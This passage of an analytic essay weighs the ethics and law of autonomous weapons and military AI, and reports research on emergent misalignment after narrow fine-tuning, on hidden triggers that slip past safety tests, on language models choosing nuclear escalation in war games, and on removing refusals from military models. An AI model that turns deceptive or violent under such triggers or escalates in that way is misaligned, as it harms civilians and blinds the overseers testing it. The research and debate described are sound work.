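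Institutions can also assign responsibility in advance. The Holy See, the government of the Catholic Church, asked for this in a paper to the CCW's review conference in November 2026. According to RIIAL's *Santa Sede*, the Holy See insists that nobody can transfer responsibility to "the machine", and that those who design, train, authorise and use these weapons must answer for them. Documented roles and system logs would support this. Enemark adds that the blame has to be fair. If an army named an officer beforehand to take the blame for whatever the weapon does, but she could neither understand the weapon nor intervene, she would only be a scapegoat, and the real cause of the harm would remain.

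The same problem arises when a human approves each attack. Shany's *Red Herring, Meaningful Human Control and the Autonomous Weapons Systems Debate* discusses the Gospel, software that recommends targets to the Israeli army. A former chief of staff said it produced about 100 targets a day in Gaza in May 2021, whereas human analysts used to produce about 50 a year. An officer who reviewed 100 targets in an eight-hour shift would have less than five minutes for each. Blaming her for a mistake may be no fairer than blaming a commander who launched an autonomous weapon. Shany argues that the focus on autonomous weapons may be a red herring, since armies already use other AI systems that raise the same questions about control and accountability.

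### Dignity, shells and mines

Sparrow's argument is mainly about cases in which something goes wrong, but the argument from dignity applies even to the three men on the second hill, whom the machine could lawfully attack.

Peter Asaro argued in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012) that people have a duty not to give a machine the authority to start using lethal force. Drawing on human rights and due process, he argued that a decision to take a life needs a human being's considered judgment, as a court's verdict does. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, raised a similar question in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council. He wrote that if it is wrong in principle for a machine to decide to kill, then no level of technical competence can justify using such a machine.

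The argument has these steps:

1. A fighter whom his enemy may lawfully kill is still a person, and his enemy owes him some respect.
2. That respect requires someone who understands what death is to consider whether he should die.
3. A machine does not understand this.
4. So a machine that decides to kill him wrongs him, even if the attack is lawful and hits the right man.

The usual reply is that killing people with shells or mines shows them no respect either. A gunner 15 kilometres away could have fired at the hillside from a map reference and killed all three men without seeing them. A mine would have killed whoever stepped on it. If premise 2 is true, armies have been violating people's dignity with artillery for centuries, and autonomous weapons are no different in this respect.

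Some people would accept this conclusion about mines, which most states have banned, although the campaign against them was largely about the civilians they maimed. Very few would accept it about artillery. Those who don't can try to distinguish shells from autonomous weapons by saying that a shell decides nothing. The gunner made the decision and may lie awake over it, whereas an autonomous weapon sorts people into those it will kill and those it won't. Payne's *Vatican To UN Weapons Conference* reports that the Holy See's paper similarly accuses AI in war of "reducing victims to data". But it is hard to see why a machine that examines a man before killing him insults him more than a shell that examines nobody, and a villager would surely prefer a weapon that examined her and didn't fire.

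Someone could relax premise 2 to let the consideration happen before the launch. The officer who launched the weapon thought about what sort of people it would kill, in what area and for how long, and the gunner does about as much. If that is enough for the gunner, the argument only requires officers to think carefully before a launch, and a weapon with strict limits on its targets, area and time could meet that requirement.

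The objection seems strongest when the machine replaces someone like the corporal, who could see the men. He might have noticed that one of them was about 15 years old, or simply found that he couldn't fire. Replacing him with a machine removes that possibility, but replacing a barrage with the same machine loses very little and may save many civilians. So the argument from dignity is a reason to object to some autonomous weapons, depending on what they replace.

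### Whether a machine needs the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser (2015) made two objections in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*. One is that nobody can capture moral judgment in a list of rules, so a machine cannot reproduce it. This clearly applies to Arkin's ethical governor, which checked each attack against such a list. The objection is weaker against language models, which learn from examples instead of working through a list of rules. However, Purves and his co-authors also thought that moral judgment needs abilities, such as moral imagination, that no robot could have.

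Enemark similarly argues that in some dilemmas, following a rule and breaking it both lead to something bad, and that no common unit exists for measuring a human life against a military objective. This may well be true, but soldiers don't have such a unit either. If the worry is that the machine will therefore choose badly, it doesn't apply to the machine on the hillside, which by assumption kills the wrong people less often than soldiers do.

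The other objection of Purves, Jenkins and Strawser does apply there:

1. When someone takes a life, it matters morally why they did it, as well as whether the killing was permissible.
2. A machine does not act for moral reasons, and perhaps not for reasons at all.
3. So when a machine kills, something is morally missing, even if a good soldier would have done exactly the same.

"Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons" describes a racist who joins an army fighting a just war because he wants to kill people of the enemy's ethnicity. He obeys every rule and attacks only lawful targets, but most people would still find it disturbing to send him to fight. An autonomous weapon isn't much like the racist, because it hates nobody, but it may be like a soldier who feels nothing about killing and does it only because the regulations tell him to.

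The Holy See draws a related distinction between a choice and a decision. The Catholic Bishops' Conference of England and Wales' *Holy See* reports that Archbishop Balestrero said machines merely produce technical, algorithmic choices. A decision, in his sense, also involves considering values and duties.

Mercy is a good test of whether the missing reasons matter. Enemark notes that people have sometimes spared an enemy soldier whom the rules allowed them to kill, and he describes a loss of "moral opportunity" when machines replace people who might have shown such compassion. Suppose that soldiers on the hillsides spared one group in 50. In about 1,000 encounters with groups of three, that would save around 60 people, nearly all of them fighters. The machine would kill those people, but it would also avoid about 15 wrongful attacks, saving about 45 civilians. Under the law, this would be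 an improvement even though more people died overall.

If human soldiers spare one lawful target in 50 out of mercy, an engineer could program the weapon to spare one in 50 at random, and as many fighters would survive. This would satisfy someone who objects to the additional deaths, but not someone who cares why a fighter is spared, since a random choice isn't mercy. Matching the survival rate more closely wouldn't meet that second objection.

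One reply is that the reasons that matter belong to the people who send the weapon. The corporal's missile has no reasons, and nobody objects to it on that ground. The officer who launched the autonomous weapon had a good reason, to stop the shelling of the village, and the men died because the officer acted on it. Purves and his co-authors could answer that the officer's reason explains why the weapon was over the hill but not why it attacked these three men. That is true, but the gunner's reason for firing at his map reference also doesn't explain why his shell hits the particular men it does.

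The objection also has limited weight. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser describe a machine's decisions as deficient in at least one respect, so they could still be better in others. For the objection to succeed in the example, the machine's lack of moral reasons has to matter more than 15 wrongful attacks in every 1,000, and few of the people living near the mortar would think it did.

If the objection is sound, it applies to more than weapons. Suppose a hospital has one free intensive care bed and two patients who need it. A machine gives the bed to the patient the doctors would have chosen, and the other patient dies. This machine had no moral reasons either, and nobody who understands death considered the patient who died. Asaro's comparison with courts suggests that the objection also applies to a machine that sentenced prisoners. So the arguments from dignity and from reasons are arguments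 against letting machines make grave decisions about people. They are separate from alignment in the usual sense, because even a perfectly reliable machine would not satisfy them.

The most ambitious form of value alignment might satisfy them. If somebody built a machine that recognised people as people and cared what happened to them, premise 2 would be false. Purves and his co-authors think such a machine is impossible in principle, and Enemark describes opponents of autonomous weapons who also hold that AI is incapable of moral agency. Most work on value alignment aims only to make systems behave as if they had good values, and success at that would not settle whether a machine can act for moral reasons.

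### More attacks and more wars

Some objections to a lawful weapon concern its consequences rather than dignity or reasons. Enemark points out that machines could reduce unjust harm in each incident but increase it overall by making political violence more common. An army with a cheaper and safer way to attack may attack more often.

Let soldiers make *n* attacks with an error rate of *e*, and let machines make *m* attacks with an error rate of *f*. The machines carry out more wrongful attacks in total whenever

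*m/n > e/f*.

On the hillsides, *e/f* is 20/5, or 4. If the army makes 5,000 attacks with machines instead of 1,000 with soldiers, it will kill the wrong people in 25 attacks instead of 20, even though each attack is a quarter as likely to be a mistake. Judging by the Gospel's 100 targets a day, software can probably increase the supply of targets far more than fourfold, although an army may not attack every target on a list.

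Leaders may also find it easier to start a war if they don't have to think about who is killing whom. According to Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026), Pope Francis and Pope Leo XIV have argued that leaving lethal decisions to algorithms shields politicians and commanders from the moral weight of what they do. This is plausible, but leaders have started many wars while fully aware of what soldiers would do.

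Enemark also worries about judging machines by how badly people behave. If poor training raised the soldiers' wrongful attacks from 20 to 40 in every 1,000, a machine with 30 would count as an improvement, although it would be worse than the soldiers used to be. A regulator could avoid this by setting a limit that stays the same when soldiers get worse.

### Which objections better engineering could remove

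The table sorts these objections by whether engineers could remove them, and shows which of four organisations now raise them.

| Objection | Could better engineering remove it? | Who raises it now |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon is unreliable and attacks people whom the law protects | Yes, in principle | Red Cross, Holy See, Stop Killer Robots, Anthropic |
| Nobody can fairly answer for a wrongful killing | Mostly, by making the weapon predictable | Holy See, Stop Killer Robots |
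| Opposing machines react to one another and escalate the fighting | Only in part, since the enemy designs some of the machines | Holy See |
| Police, armed groups or criminals misuse the weapon | Only in part, since its owners may remove the safeguards | Red Cross |
| Leaders no longer feel the moral weight of killing | No | Holy See |
| A machine makes a life-and-death decision about a person | No | Red Cross, Holy See |
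| The machine has no moral reason to kill | Not unless machines can have moral reasons | Holy See |

Anthropic's stated objection appears only in the first row. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued in February 2026 that current frontier models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. This objection no longer applies once models are reliable enough, and it doesn't commit the company to any view about the machine on the hillside.

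Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign for a treaty, wants to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others. Four days before the November conference, it issued a joint statement with two other organisations (reproduced in Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026). They called the ethical concerns profound, but the dangers they listed were unlawful killings, indiscriminate attacks, algorithmic bias and weaker accountability, all of which better engineering could reduce. Focusing on these dangers is probably sensible in a negotiation, because a government can worry about unlawful killings without holding a particular view of human dignity. However, it leaves the campaign with a weaker case against a weapon that avoids them.

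The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a ban on autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence or whose target profile represents people. It would allow other autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and warships. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) defends the ban mainly on grounds of risk. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of breaking the law, especially the rules protecting fighters who are wounded, sick or surrendering. It adds that police might use them, and that states and armed groups might modify or misuse them. Making the weapons more reliable would not stop such misuse, and might make them more useful to a militia that wanted to kill particular people.

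Risk also explains why the ICRC would treat tanks differently from people. A tank is nearly always a military object. The ICRC would keep autonomous weapons away from objects that are military only because of how someone uses them, since a civilian bus that soldiers borrowed in the morning may be an ordinary bus again by the time a missile arrives. But a tank usually has a crew. If a machine violates a man's dignity by deciding to kill him when he is on foot, it is hard to see why the same isn't true when he is in a tank. The proposed rule makes good sense as a way to reduce mistakes, but much less sense as an application of the argument from dignity.

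The ICRC has an ethical objection too. Its *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* lists the delegation of life-and-death decisions to machines separately from the risks to civilians and the difficulty of complying with the law. It also says the aim is not to ban all autonomous weapons. The ICRC therefore seems to consider the ethical problem serious, but not a reason to prohibit every machine that might kill someone.

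The Holy See comes closest to saying that a perfectly lawful weapon would still be wrong, though it took some time to separate this from the claim that machines cannot obey the law. In a 2014 statement carried by Vatican Radio's *Archb. Tomasi* (2014), it said that autonomous weapons had a deficit that respect for the law of war alone could not address. It then said that the weapons lacked the human qualities needed to comply with that law, which would make it unnecessary to decide whether compliance was enough.

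The Holy See's November 2026 paper separates the two claims more clearly. According to RIIAL, it treats obedience to the law of war as indispensable but says this leaves open the prior question of whether anyone may delegate the use of lethal force at all. The paper answers that machines "can make only calculations", while moral judgment involves conscience, personal responsibility and recognising others as people. It also objects on practical grounds, warning about biased data, cyberattacks and unforeseen reactions between opposing algorithms.

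The Holy See asks for a broader remedy than the ICRC does. Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems* quotes its call for a moratorium on developing and using these weapons, with a specific prohibition on any that target people or "whose use can be expected to cause accidental human casualties". Read literally, this might rule out an autonomous attack on a tank, if the death of its crew would count as accidental. The conference adopted neither measure. Avvenire's *A Ginevra un'Intesa di facciata sui killer robot* (2026) reported that states agreed to spend two years working on an instrument that may or may not be binding.

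The Holy See's paper also appeals to the Martens clause, which has appeared in treaties on the law of war since 1899. Where no specific rule applies, the clause leaves people under the protection of the principles of humanity and "the dictates of public conscience". If offending public conscience is enough to make a weapon unlawful, the attack on the second hill could not be lawful and yet wrong because the weapon offended public conscience. Lawyers disagree about whether the clause has that much force. Applying it would also mean finding out what public conscience requires, and people who object to autonomous weapons because they expect them to kill civilians might not object to one that made a quarter as many mistakes as the soldiers.

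## Whether lethal use can be kept apart from a model's other values

A government could allow an autonomous weapon to attack people and still want the AI in its hospitals to put patients first. Keeping the two uses separate used to be easy because the systems had almost nothing in common. The software in a Harpy loitering munition, for example, can't give medical advice. But by 2026, civilians were asking Claude about their symptoms while the Pentagon was reportedly using it, through Maven, in the war with Iran.

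A developer who wants to separate lethal use from a model's other values now has to do it within one model, or at least within the research programme that produced it. The separation could fail if training for lethal work changes how the model behaves towards everyone else, or if the restraint it learned for civilian use breaks down in a war.

### Training on insecure code

Fine-tuning is extra training that adapts a finished model to a particular job. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that it can also change how a model behaves well outside that job. They fine-tuned models including OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for ordinary code and the assistant supplied code with security holes, without mentioning them. The models then gave alarming answers to questions unrelated to code. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the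 models praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

The rate of misaligned answers depended on the questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports a rate of 20 per cent on eight selected questions, but 6 per cent on 48 questions that Betley's team had registered in advance. The lower figure is probably fairer. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that Betley's team picked the eight questions afterwards because they produced interesting behaviour.

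Betley's team also trained models on two control datasets:

| What the user asked for | What the assistant supplied | Broad misalignment in the original tests |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary code | Insecure code, with no warning | Yes |
| Ordinary code | Secure code | No |
| Insecure code, for a legitimate purpose such as teaching | The same insecure code | No |

The teaching control matters most for weapons. Its answers were identical to the ones that had caused the effect, so the code alone can't explain it. Betley's team suggested that the effect depends on whether the assistant's behaviour has an innocent explanation. Someone who slips a security hole into a stranger's program is probably malicious, while someone who writes the same code for a teacher is only doing what the teacher asked. If that is right, a model trained to help officers who openly ask for lawful strikes might keep its other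 values, because nothing in the training suggests malice.

Later experiments make the teaching control look less reassuring. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1, a newer model, on the teaching data, and it answered ordinary questions almost perfectly. But when they wrapped the same questions in a note about preparing materials for a class, it gave misaligned answers 7.1 per cent of the time. GPT-4o, trained on the same data, did so only 0.3 per cent of the time with the note. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with or without it. A legitimate purpose in the training data seems to have largely prevented the problem in GPT-4o but hidden it in GPT-4.1.

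Nadaf's results, from a much smaller open model, are even less clear. Training on insecure code produced 1.8 to 5.2 per cent misaligned answers, and training on the teaching version produced 4.5 to 8 per cent, the opposite of the expected order. His more sensitive measurements, though, found a small difference in the expected direction at the first step of training. These results don't refute the original one, because they come from a single model in which the effect is weak to begin with. But an armed force would be unwise to assume that writing "for lawful purposes" on every training example makes the training safe.

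### Which models, and which remedies

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models. They compared the effects of training on insecure code and on secure code, because any fine-tuning can damage a model's behaviour a little. Some tests had the models finish a sentence, such as one about what the speaker would do if someone betrayed their trust. After training on secure code, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote that it would end the friendship, but after training on insecure code it described tracking the person down with a gun, making them beg for their life and shooting them.

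GPT-4o showed the effect, but only two of the 12 open models did so consistently. Both have more than 200 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. This suggests the effect is less of a concern for a small model fine-tuned to run on a drone than for the most capable model a ministry can buy.

The training data also matter a lot. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that bad advice in many fields has the same effect as bad code, even on models that never had safety training. Yet *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that misalignment fell sharply when only the format of the data changed, for instance from advice to coding, and the content stayed the same. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (2026), the spread of misalignment varied more with the type of task than with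 the subject area. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) shows that two models with the same overall rate of misalignment can have quite different faults. So nobody can simply apply a percentage from the coding experiments to military training.

One remedy is to stop training early. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models usually learned to write insecure code well before they became broadly misaligned. In five of seven cases, stopping early avoided the broader misalignment while keeping at least 90 per cent of the skill. In the other two, it kept 75 and 87 per cent. In medical training, early stopping prevented a spread to untruthfulness in 67 per cent of cases. They also found that the misalignment was harder to separate when the lesson was closer in meaning to the harm. Choosing people to attack is very close in meaning to violence, so early stopping may work less well for models trained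 to do it.

Developers can also add harmless examples. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that 200 of them were enough to suppress the effect after training on insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues used up to 10,000, and their model behaved well on the standard questions. But 0.41 per cent of its answers were still misaligned when they asked it to format them as Python code, as in the original training.

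They got a clearer result when they trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 per cent of which were for poisoned fish and the rest harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers when a user complained of being bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

A third remedy, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training that asks for the bad behaviour or explains it, so that the model is less likely to adopt it generally. The developer removes the instruction before anyone uses the model. This helps, but Dubiński and colleagues found that instructions of a similar form, even some with the opposite meaning, could bring the behaviour back. According to *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), instructions bring the behaviour back most strongly when they put the model in an internal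 state close to the one it was in during training.

Nadaf went further and blocked part of the model's internal activity throughout training. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero, but the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour it was being trained on. An army using this method to teach a model a new skill would therefore not get that skill.

These hidden triggers make ordinary safety tests easy to misread. Let *p* be the share of test questions that resemble the training data, *r* the rate of misaligned answers to those questions, and *s* the rate for all the others. The test as a whole reports

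*pr + (1 − p)s*.

For GPT-4.1 trained on the teaching data, *r* was 7.1 per cent and *s* was close to zero. If one test question in 100 mentions a class, the overall rate is about 0.07 per cent, and the developer may reasonably think nothing is wrong. A model trained on military data could pass a civilian test in the same way, then misbehave when a veteran asks about his medication and mentions his old regiment.

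### Training on targets

There appears to be no published experiment in which researchers trained a language model on targeting and then tested the rest of its behaviour. Schreiber and Goldstein give a hypothetical example of a defence ministry that trains a model to refuse less and accidentally gets one that deceives its users, but they didn't test whether this would happen.

The closest work seems to be *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026). They argue that soldiers need accurate answers quickly and that current models refuse too many legitimate military questions. They removed most refusals from a model already tuned for military use, which raised its answer rate by 66.5 percentage points and reduced its performance on other military tasks by only 2 per cent on average. However, these figures don't measure whether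 the model became less honest with its users or more dangerous to civilians, which could happen even if it remained good at military tasks.

The coding experiments suggest that training a model on targets could affect its other values. The risk is probably greatest if the examples show an assistant doing something underhand, such as recommending a strike without mentioning the school next door. Training on lethal tasks wouldn't necessarily make a model cruel, though. An assistant that points out the school, explains the rule of proportionality and advises waiting is behaving conscientiously, even though the subject is killing. Simple image recognisers don't carry this risk, because a program that only sorts tanks from tractors doesn't answer questions about medicine or friendship, or do anything else that the training could affect.

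Researchers could test whether targeting stays separate from a model's other values by training three models, each on a different set of examples. In the first set, an assistant recommends unlawful strikes without saying they are unlawful. In the second, it recommends lawful strikes and gives reasons. In the third, it drafts the unlawful recommendations openly, for a class of military lawyers learning to spot them. The researchers could then ask all three models about sick children, loans and family quarrels, with and without military language in the question. Until somebody does this, claims either way are mostly guesses.

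A company can avoid much of the problem by fine-tuning a copy for the armed forces and leaving everyone else with the original, whose parameters haven't changed. This is a good argument for technical separation, which may be all that civilian users need, but separation doesn't protect the officers who use the copy. The insecure-code models had learned to give their own users something harmful without telling them, and an officer wouldn't want that behavior in a system that describes what is on the ridge. The copy's output also has to stay out of the civilian model's training. Schreiber and Goldstein cite earlier work by Cloud and colleagues showing that misalignment can spread when one model learns from another's output.

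### Civilian restraint in war games

Armed forces may use a model that a company has trained to be helpful and harmless to the public, without fine-tuning it themselves. It then matters whether that training still works when the subject is war.

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, tested this with models that are now old. In each simulation, a single model played the leaders of eight invented countries for 14 days. Each day it could choose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear strike. The researchers scored each action, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear escalation. They ran each of five models ten times in each of three scenarios, one of which began with no conflict.

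All five models showed some form of escalation. In the neutral scenario, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from about 10 to 26, with sudden jumps that the researchers couldn't predict. The most useful comparison is between two versions of GPT-4. In the same scenario, the public version took no nuclear actions, while GPT-4-Base chose them about 7 per cent of the time, once with the explanation "We have it! Let's use it." Only the public version had been through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer.

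Civilian training therefore seems to have made a large difference in a simulated war, although the comparison isn't perfect. The training also teaches models to follow instructions, so some of the base model's strikes may have come from confusion rather than aggression. The base model could also read less text at once, so the researchers gave it a shorter history of events, though they report that such changes didn't significantly affect their results. They present the study as a proof of concept.

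In newer models, this restraint can depend on the situation. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. On every turn, each model assessed the crisis, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention, and then privately chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. The choices ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the game replaced a choice with a more extreme one to simulate an accident.

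At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing badly. GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most between games with and without a deadline. It lost all four of its no-deadline games against other models, usually because it held back while its opponent escalated. When the scenario set a deadline, it won six of eight games and crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in all eight.

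Payne thinks safety training creates a high threshold for escalation, which pressure can overcome, rather than an absolute limit. Even under pressure, GPT-5.2 kept some restraint. It described its nuclear strikes as confined to military targets and never deliberately chose all-out war, although accidents in the game twice escalated its choices to that level. Payne acknowledges that nobody outside OpenAI can prove that safety training caused this pattern. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so time pressure may not explain the whole change, and 21 games is a small sample. A model may play a ruthless leader in an invented crisis without being equally ruthless elsewhere, just as a person can when playing a board game.

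*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) is a useful check because it tests single decisions rather than long games. The researchers gave eight models 151 scenarios, varied the country and the wording, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of answers. Actual use was much rarer, at 1.9 per cent for the model that chose it most often.

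That sounds very different from 95 per cent, but Payne counted games and Jensen and colleagues counted answers. Suppose a model uses a nuclear weapon in 2 per cent of its decisions, and a game lasts 16 turns with two players. The chance that at least one of the 32 decisions is nuclear is

1 − 0.98³² ≈ 0.48.

So a rare choice can still appear in almost half the games. The rest of the gap may come from the pressure of a long contest, or from differences between the models and the questions. When Jensen and colleagues repeated the same escalation question five times, all five choices matched only 43 per cent of the time, so an officer who asks once doesn't learn much about what the model would usually recommend.

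These experiments suggest that a model's civilian values affect what it does in war, but not reliably. An armed force might want to change those values, because GPT-5.2's caution made it lose, and a general might reasonably see that caution as a defect in an adviser. Nobody has published an experiment that does roughly what he would be doing if he had it trained out of the model.

### Methods that serve whoever uses them

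Alignment research can contribute to weapons even if no civilian model is ever used in one. Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue in *Position* that alignment methods are dual use because they work equally well no matter who chooses the values. Their subject is censorship and manipulation rather than weapons. A developer can filter training data to remove bomb-making instructions or references to a historical massacre. The same kind of training can teach a model to refuse to help a terrorist or to refuse to criticise a ruling party. They write that China's internet regulator reportedly requires companies to prepare between 5,000 and 10,000 questions that their models must decline to answer, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

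The argument also applies to weapons. If researchers find a better way to make a model follow a hospital's written policy, an army can use it to make a model follow rules of engagement, good or bad. Even research on value alignment may not be tied to particular values. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on the subject and found that most didn't define values and relied heavily on people's preferences instead. A method for training models on preferences can use a commander's preferences as easily as a nurse's.

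Ball and Hackemann don't want the research to stop. They point to reported suicides linked to badly aligned chatbots, and to criminals and terrorists who could use models without safeguards. They also expect misalignment to do more harm as AI systems act with less supervision. They consider two opposing views. Someone more worried about dual use might want to halt the work, and even welcome jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) as a way for people under repressive governments to get information. Someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated can argue that governments have other ways to censor AI, such as banning foreign models.

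That last reply works better for some weapons than for others. Armies had the Harpy long before anyone aligned a language model, and they could keep building machines like it if all alignment research stopped. But an agent that directs 40 drones is of little use to an army unless it follows orders, so ordinary progress on intent alignment would make it more useful to any army, whether careful or murderous.

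Work on reliability has a similar effect, because unreliability is one of the practical reasons not to use AI in weapons. Suppose an air force won't use an agent that attacks the wrong target in more than 1 per cent of missions, and the best agents do so in 4 per cent. Researchers who want safer hospital software then reduce the error rate to 1 per cent. The air force sends its agents on 10,000 missions, and they attack the wrong target in about 100. If nobody would otherwise have flown these missions, the research has led to about 100 wrongful attacks. If human crews would have flown them and attacked the wrong target in 2 per cent, the research has prevented about 100 wrongful attacks.

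The example assumes the air force keeps to its limit. If it would have used the agents at 4 per cent anyway, as Khlaaf's criticisms of current military AI suggest some forces might, better reliability saves lives from the start. Anthropic's safety research is also gradually weakening Amodei's objection to fully autonomous weapons on grounds of reliability.

### Models that refuse unlawful orders

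If methods for steering a model serve whoever uses them, one response is to limit what that person can make the model do. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue that developers should design AI agents to refuse to break important laws, even when the people they work for tell them to. In a war, such an agent would still help to attack an artillery battery but refuse to help attack a clinic. It would have at least one value its commander couldn't override simply by giving an order.

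The law of war gives designers rules to start from, but whether a model refuses depends on what it knows. An officer who wants to destroy a clinic can describe it as a barracks. He can also divide the work so that one copy of the model counts vehicles, another chooses a route and a third calculates the size of the warhead, and none sees the whole plan. A soldier can be deceived in the same ways, but he may discover the truth by observing his surroundings or talking to other soldiers.

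Even a model with good information would have to interpret vague rules such as proportionality, and one that refused every order of debatable legality would be useless. A sensible version of the proposal would probably have the model refuse only orders that flagrantly break the law, such as shooting people who have surrendered, and send doubtful cases to a human lawyer. Designers would still face the dilemma of a weapon that can disobey, though less often.

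The political objection is that the supplier's values would then be part of the chain of command. In a democracy, voters choose the government that directs the armed forces, and officers answer to courts and ministers, but nobody elected the people who train the model. The Decoder's *Anthropic still won't give the Pentagon unrestricted access to its AI models* (2026) reports that the Pentagon insisted, in a memo of 9 January 2026, on using commercial AI regardless of the makers' policies, as long as the use complied with American law. Anthropic wanted guarantees against mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. A senior official complained that negotiating individual uses with the company wasn't practical, and the dispute has since gone to court.

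The objection is strongest against limits that a supplier adds beyond the law. If a government may lawfully use an autonomous weapon and a company's model refuses to operate it, the company has overruled the government on a question of policy. A model that refuses only unlawful orders doesn't do this, at least in principle, because no officer has the authority to order a war crime. The Pentagon's standard of "all lawful purposes" seems to permit such a model.

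The model and the army's lawyers could still disagree about what the law allows. Suppose a captain's lawyer approves a strike and the model refuses, because the company that built it trained it on examples that reflect a stricter reading of proportionality. The captain can question his lawyer but not the people who chose the examples. The company might also change the model's reading in an update during the war. If the army belongs to another country, a foreign company would be deciding which of the army's orders were lawful.

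The military would still depend on the supplier to remove a model's refusals, however. The Decoder, citing Reuters, reports that the Pentagon would probably need Anthropic's engineers to adapt Claude, since the company has trained it to avoid potentially harmful actions. A model that never refuses also isn't neutral about orders, because somebody has decided that it should treat an officer's order as enough reason to act.

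A government could reduce the supplier's influence by having its own military lawyers write the rules for when the model should refuse an order, and by publishing as many of those rules as secrecy allows. The company would train the model to follow them, and an outside body could test whether it did. Officers would then know whose interpretation of the law the model was following and how to appeal against it. This arrangement would not restrain the ministry itself, though the model might stop a captain who ordered something the ministry had forbidden.

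## Whether law and diplomacy can treat the two apart

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, would apply to a language model used in a French hospital but not to a copy of the same model used at a French army base. Article 2 excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Constantin (2026) points out in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* that a European company refusing a military use could rely only on its contract, because no regulator could step in.

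### How the rules are divided

The word "exclusively" in Article 2 limits the military exemption. If the army lends its software to the border police, the Act applies to what the police do with it. The Act also applies to a product that a company sells for both military and civilian purposes. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its own AI convention for signature in 2024. Its Article 3 excludes national defence entirely and lets governments exempt activities that protect their national security, as long as these respect international law.

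The Council of Europe and the EU excluded military AI from their AI rules because of old divisions of power, not because they found it to be a different kind of technology. The Council of Europe's founding statute put national defence outside its remit in 1949, and the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states. The exclusions are therefore poor evidence that military AI is technically or morally separate from other AI.

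States discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 members and separate protocols on weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. They could add a protocol on autonomous weapons. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, states held informal meetings on the subject from 2014 to 2016 and then set up a group of governmental experts (GGE).

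The two bodies of law also use different tests. The AI Act's exclusion depends on what people use a system for, whereas the CCW experts' characterisation depends on what a system can do. According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said on the last day of its talks in September 2026 that the words "is capable of" govern everything after them in the text. He added that the group had considered and rejected tests based on a weapon's intended purpose or primary function. On his reading, a drone that can find and attack targets on its own seems to count as an autonomous weapon even if its owners always have an operator approve the target.

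In den Bosch also explained the phrase "specific group of targets", which seems to work as an exception. It means a group that the attack's planners have chosen themselves, such as a particular formation. If they only name a class of targets and the weapon selects within it, the weapon still counts as autonomous. This brings the experts' definition closer to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous category than their December 2025 draft was, though it doesn't settle what happens if the formation scatters before the drones arrive.

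Programs that only propose targets, such as Maven, fall outside the experts' characterisation, and those an army uses exclusively for war also fall outside the AI Act. Neither set of rules then requires the developer to test the program or an officer to spend a minimum time on each proposal.

### Weapons as practice for governing advanced AI

The Future of Life Institute thinks diplomats should use negotiations over autonomous weapons to prepare for harder ones over AGI. In his 2020 essay, Aguirre called governing these weapons a dry run and a precedent for governing AGI. If AGI sets off a dangerous race between great powers, states will need to agree on limits with rivals they don't trust, and he doubted that the institutions for this would emerge quickly or without earlier groundwork. Existing bodies that deal with AI, such as the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), avoid military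 questions, so they get no practice with the issues that would matter most in such a race.

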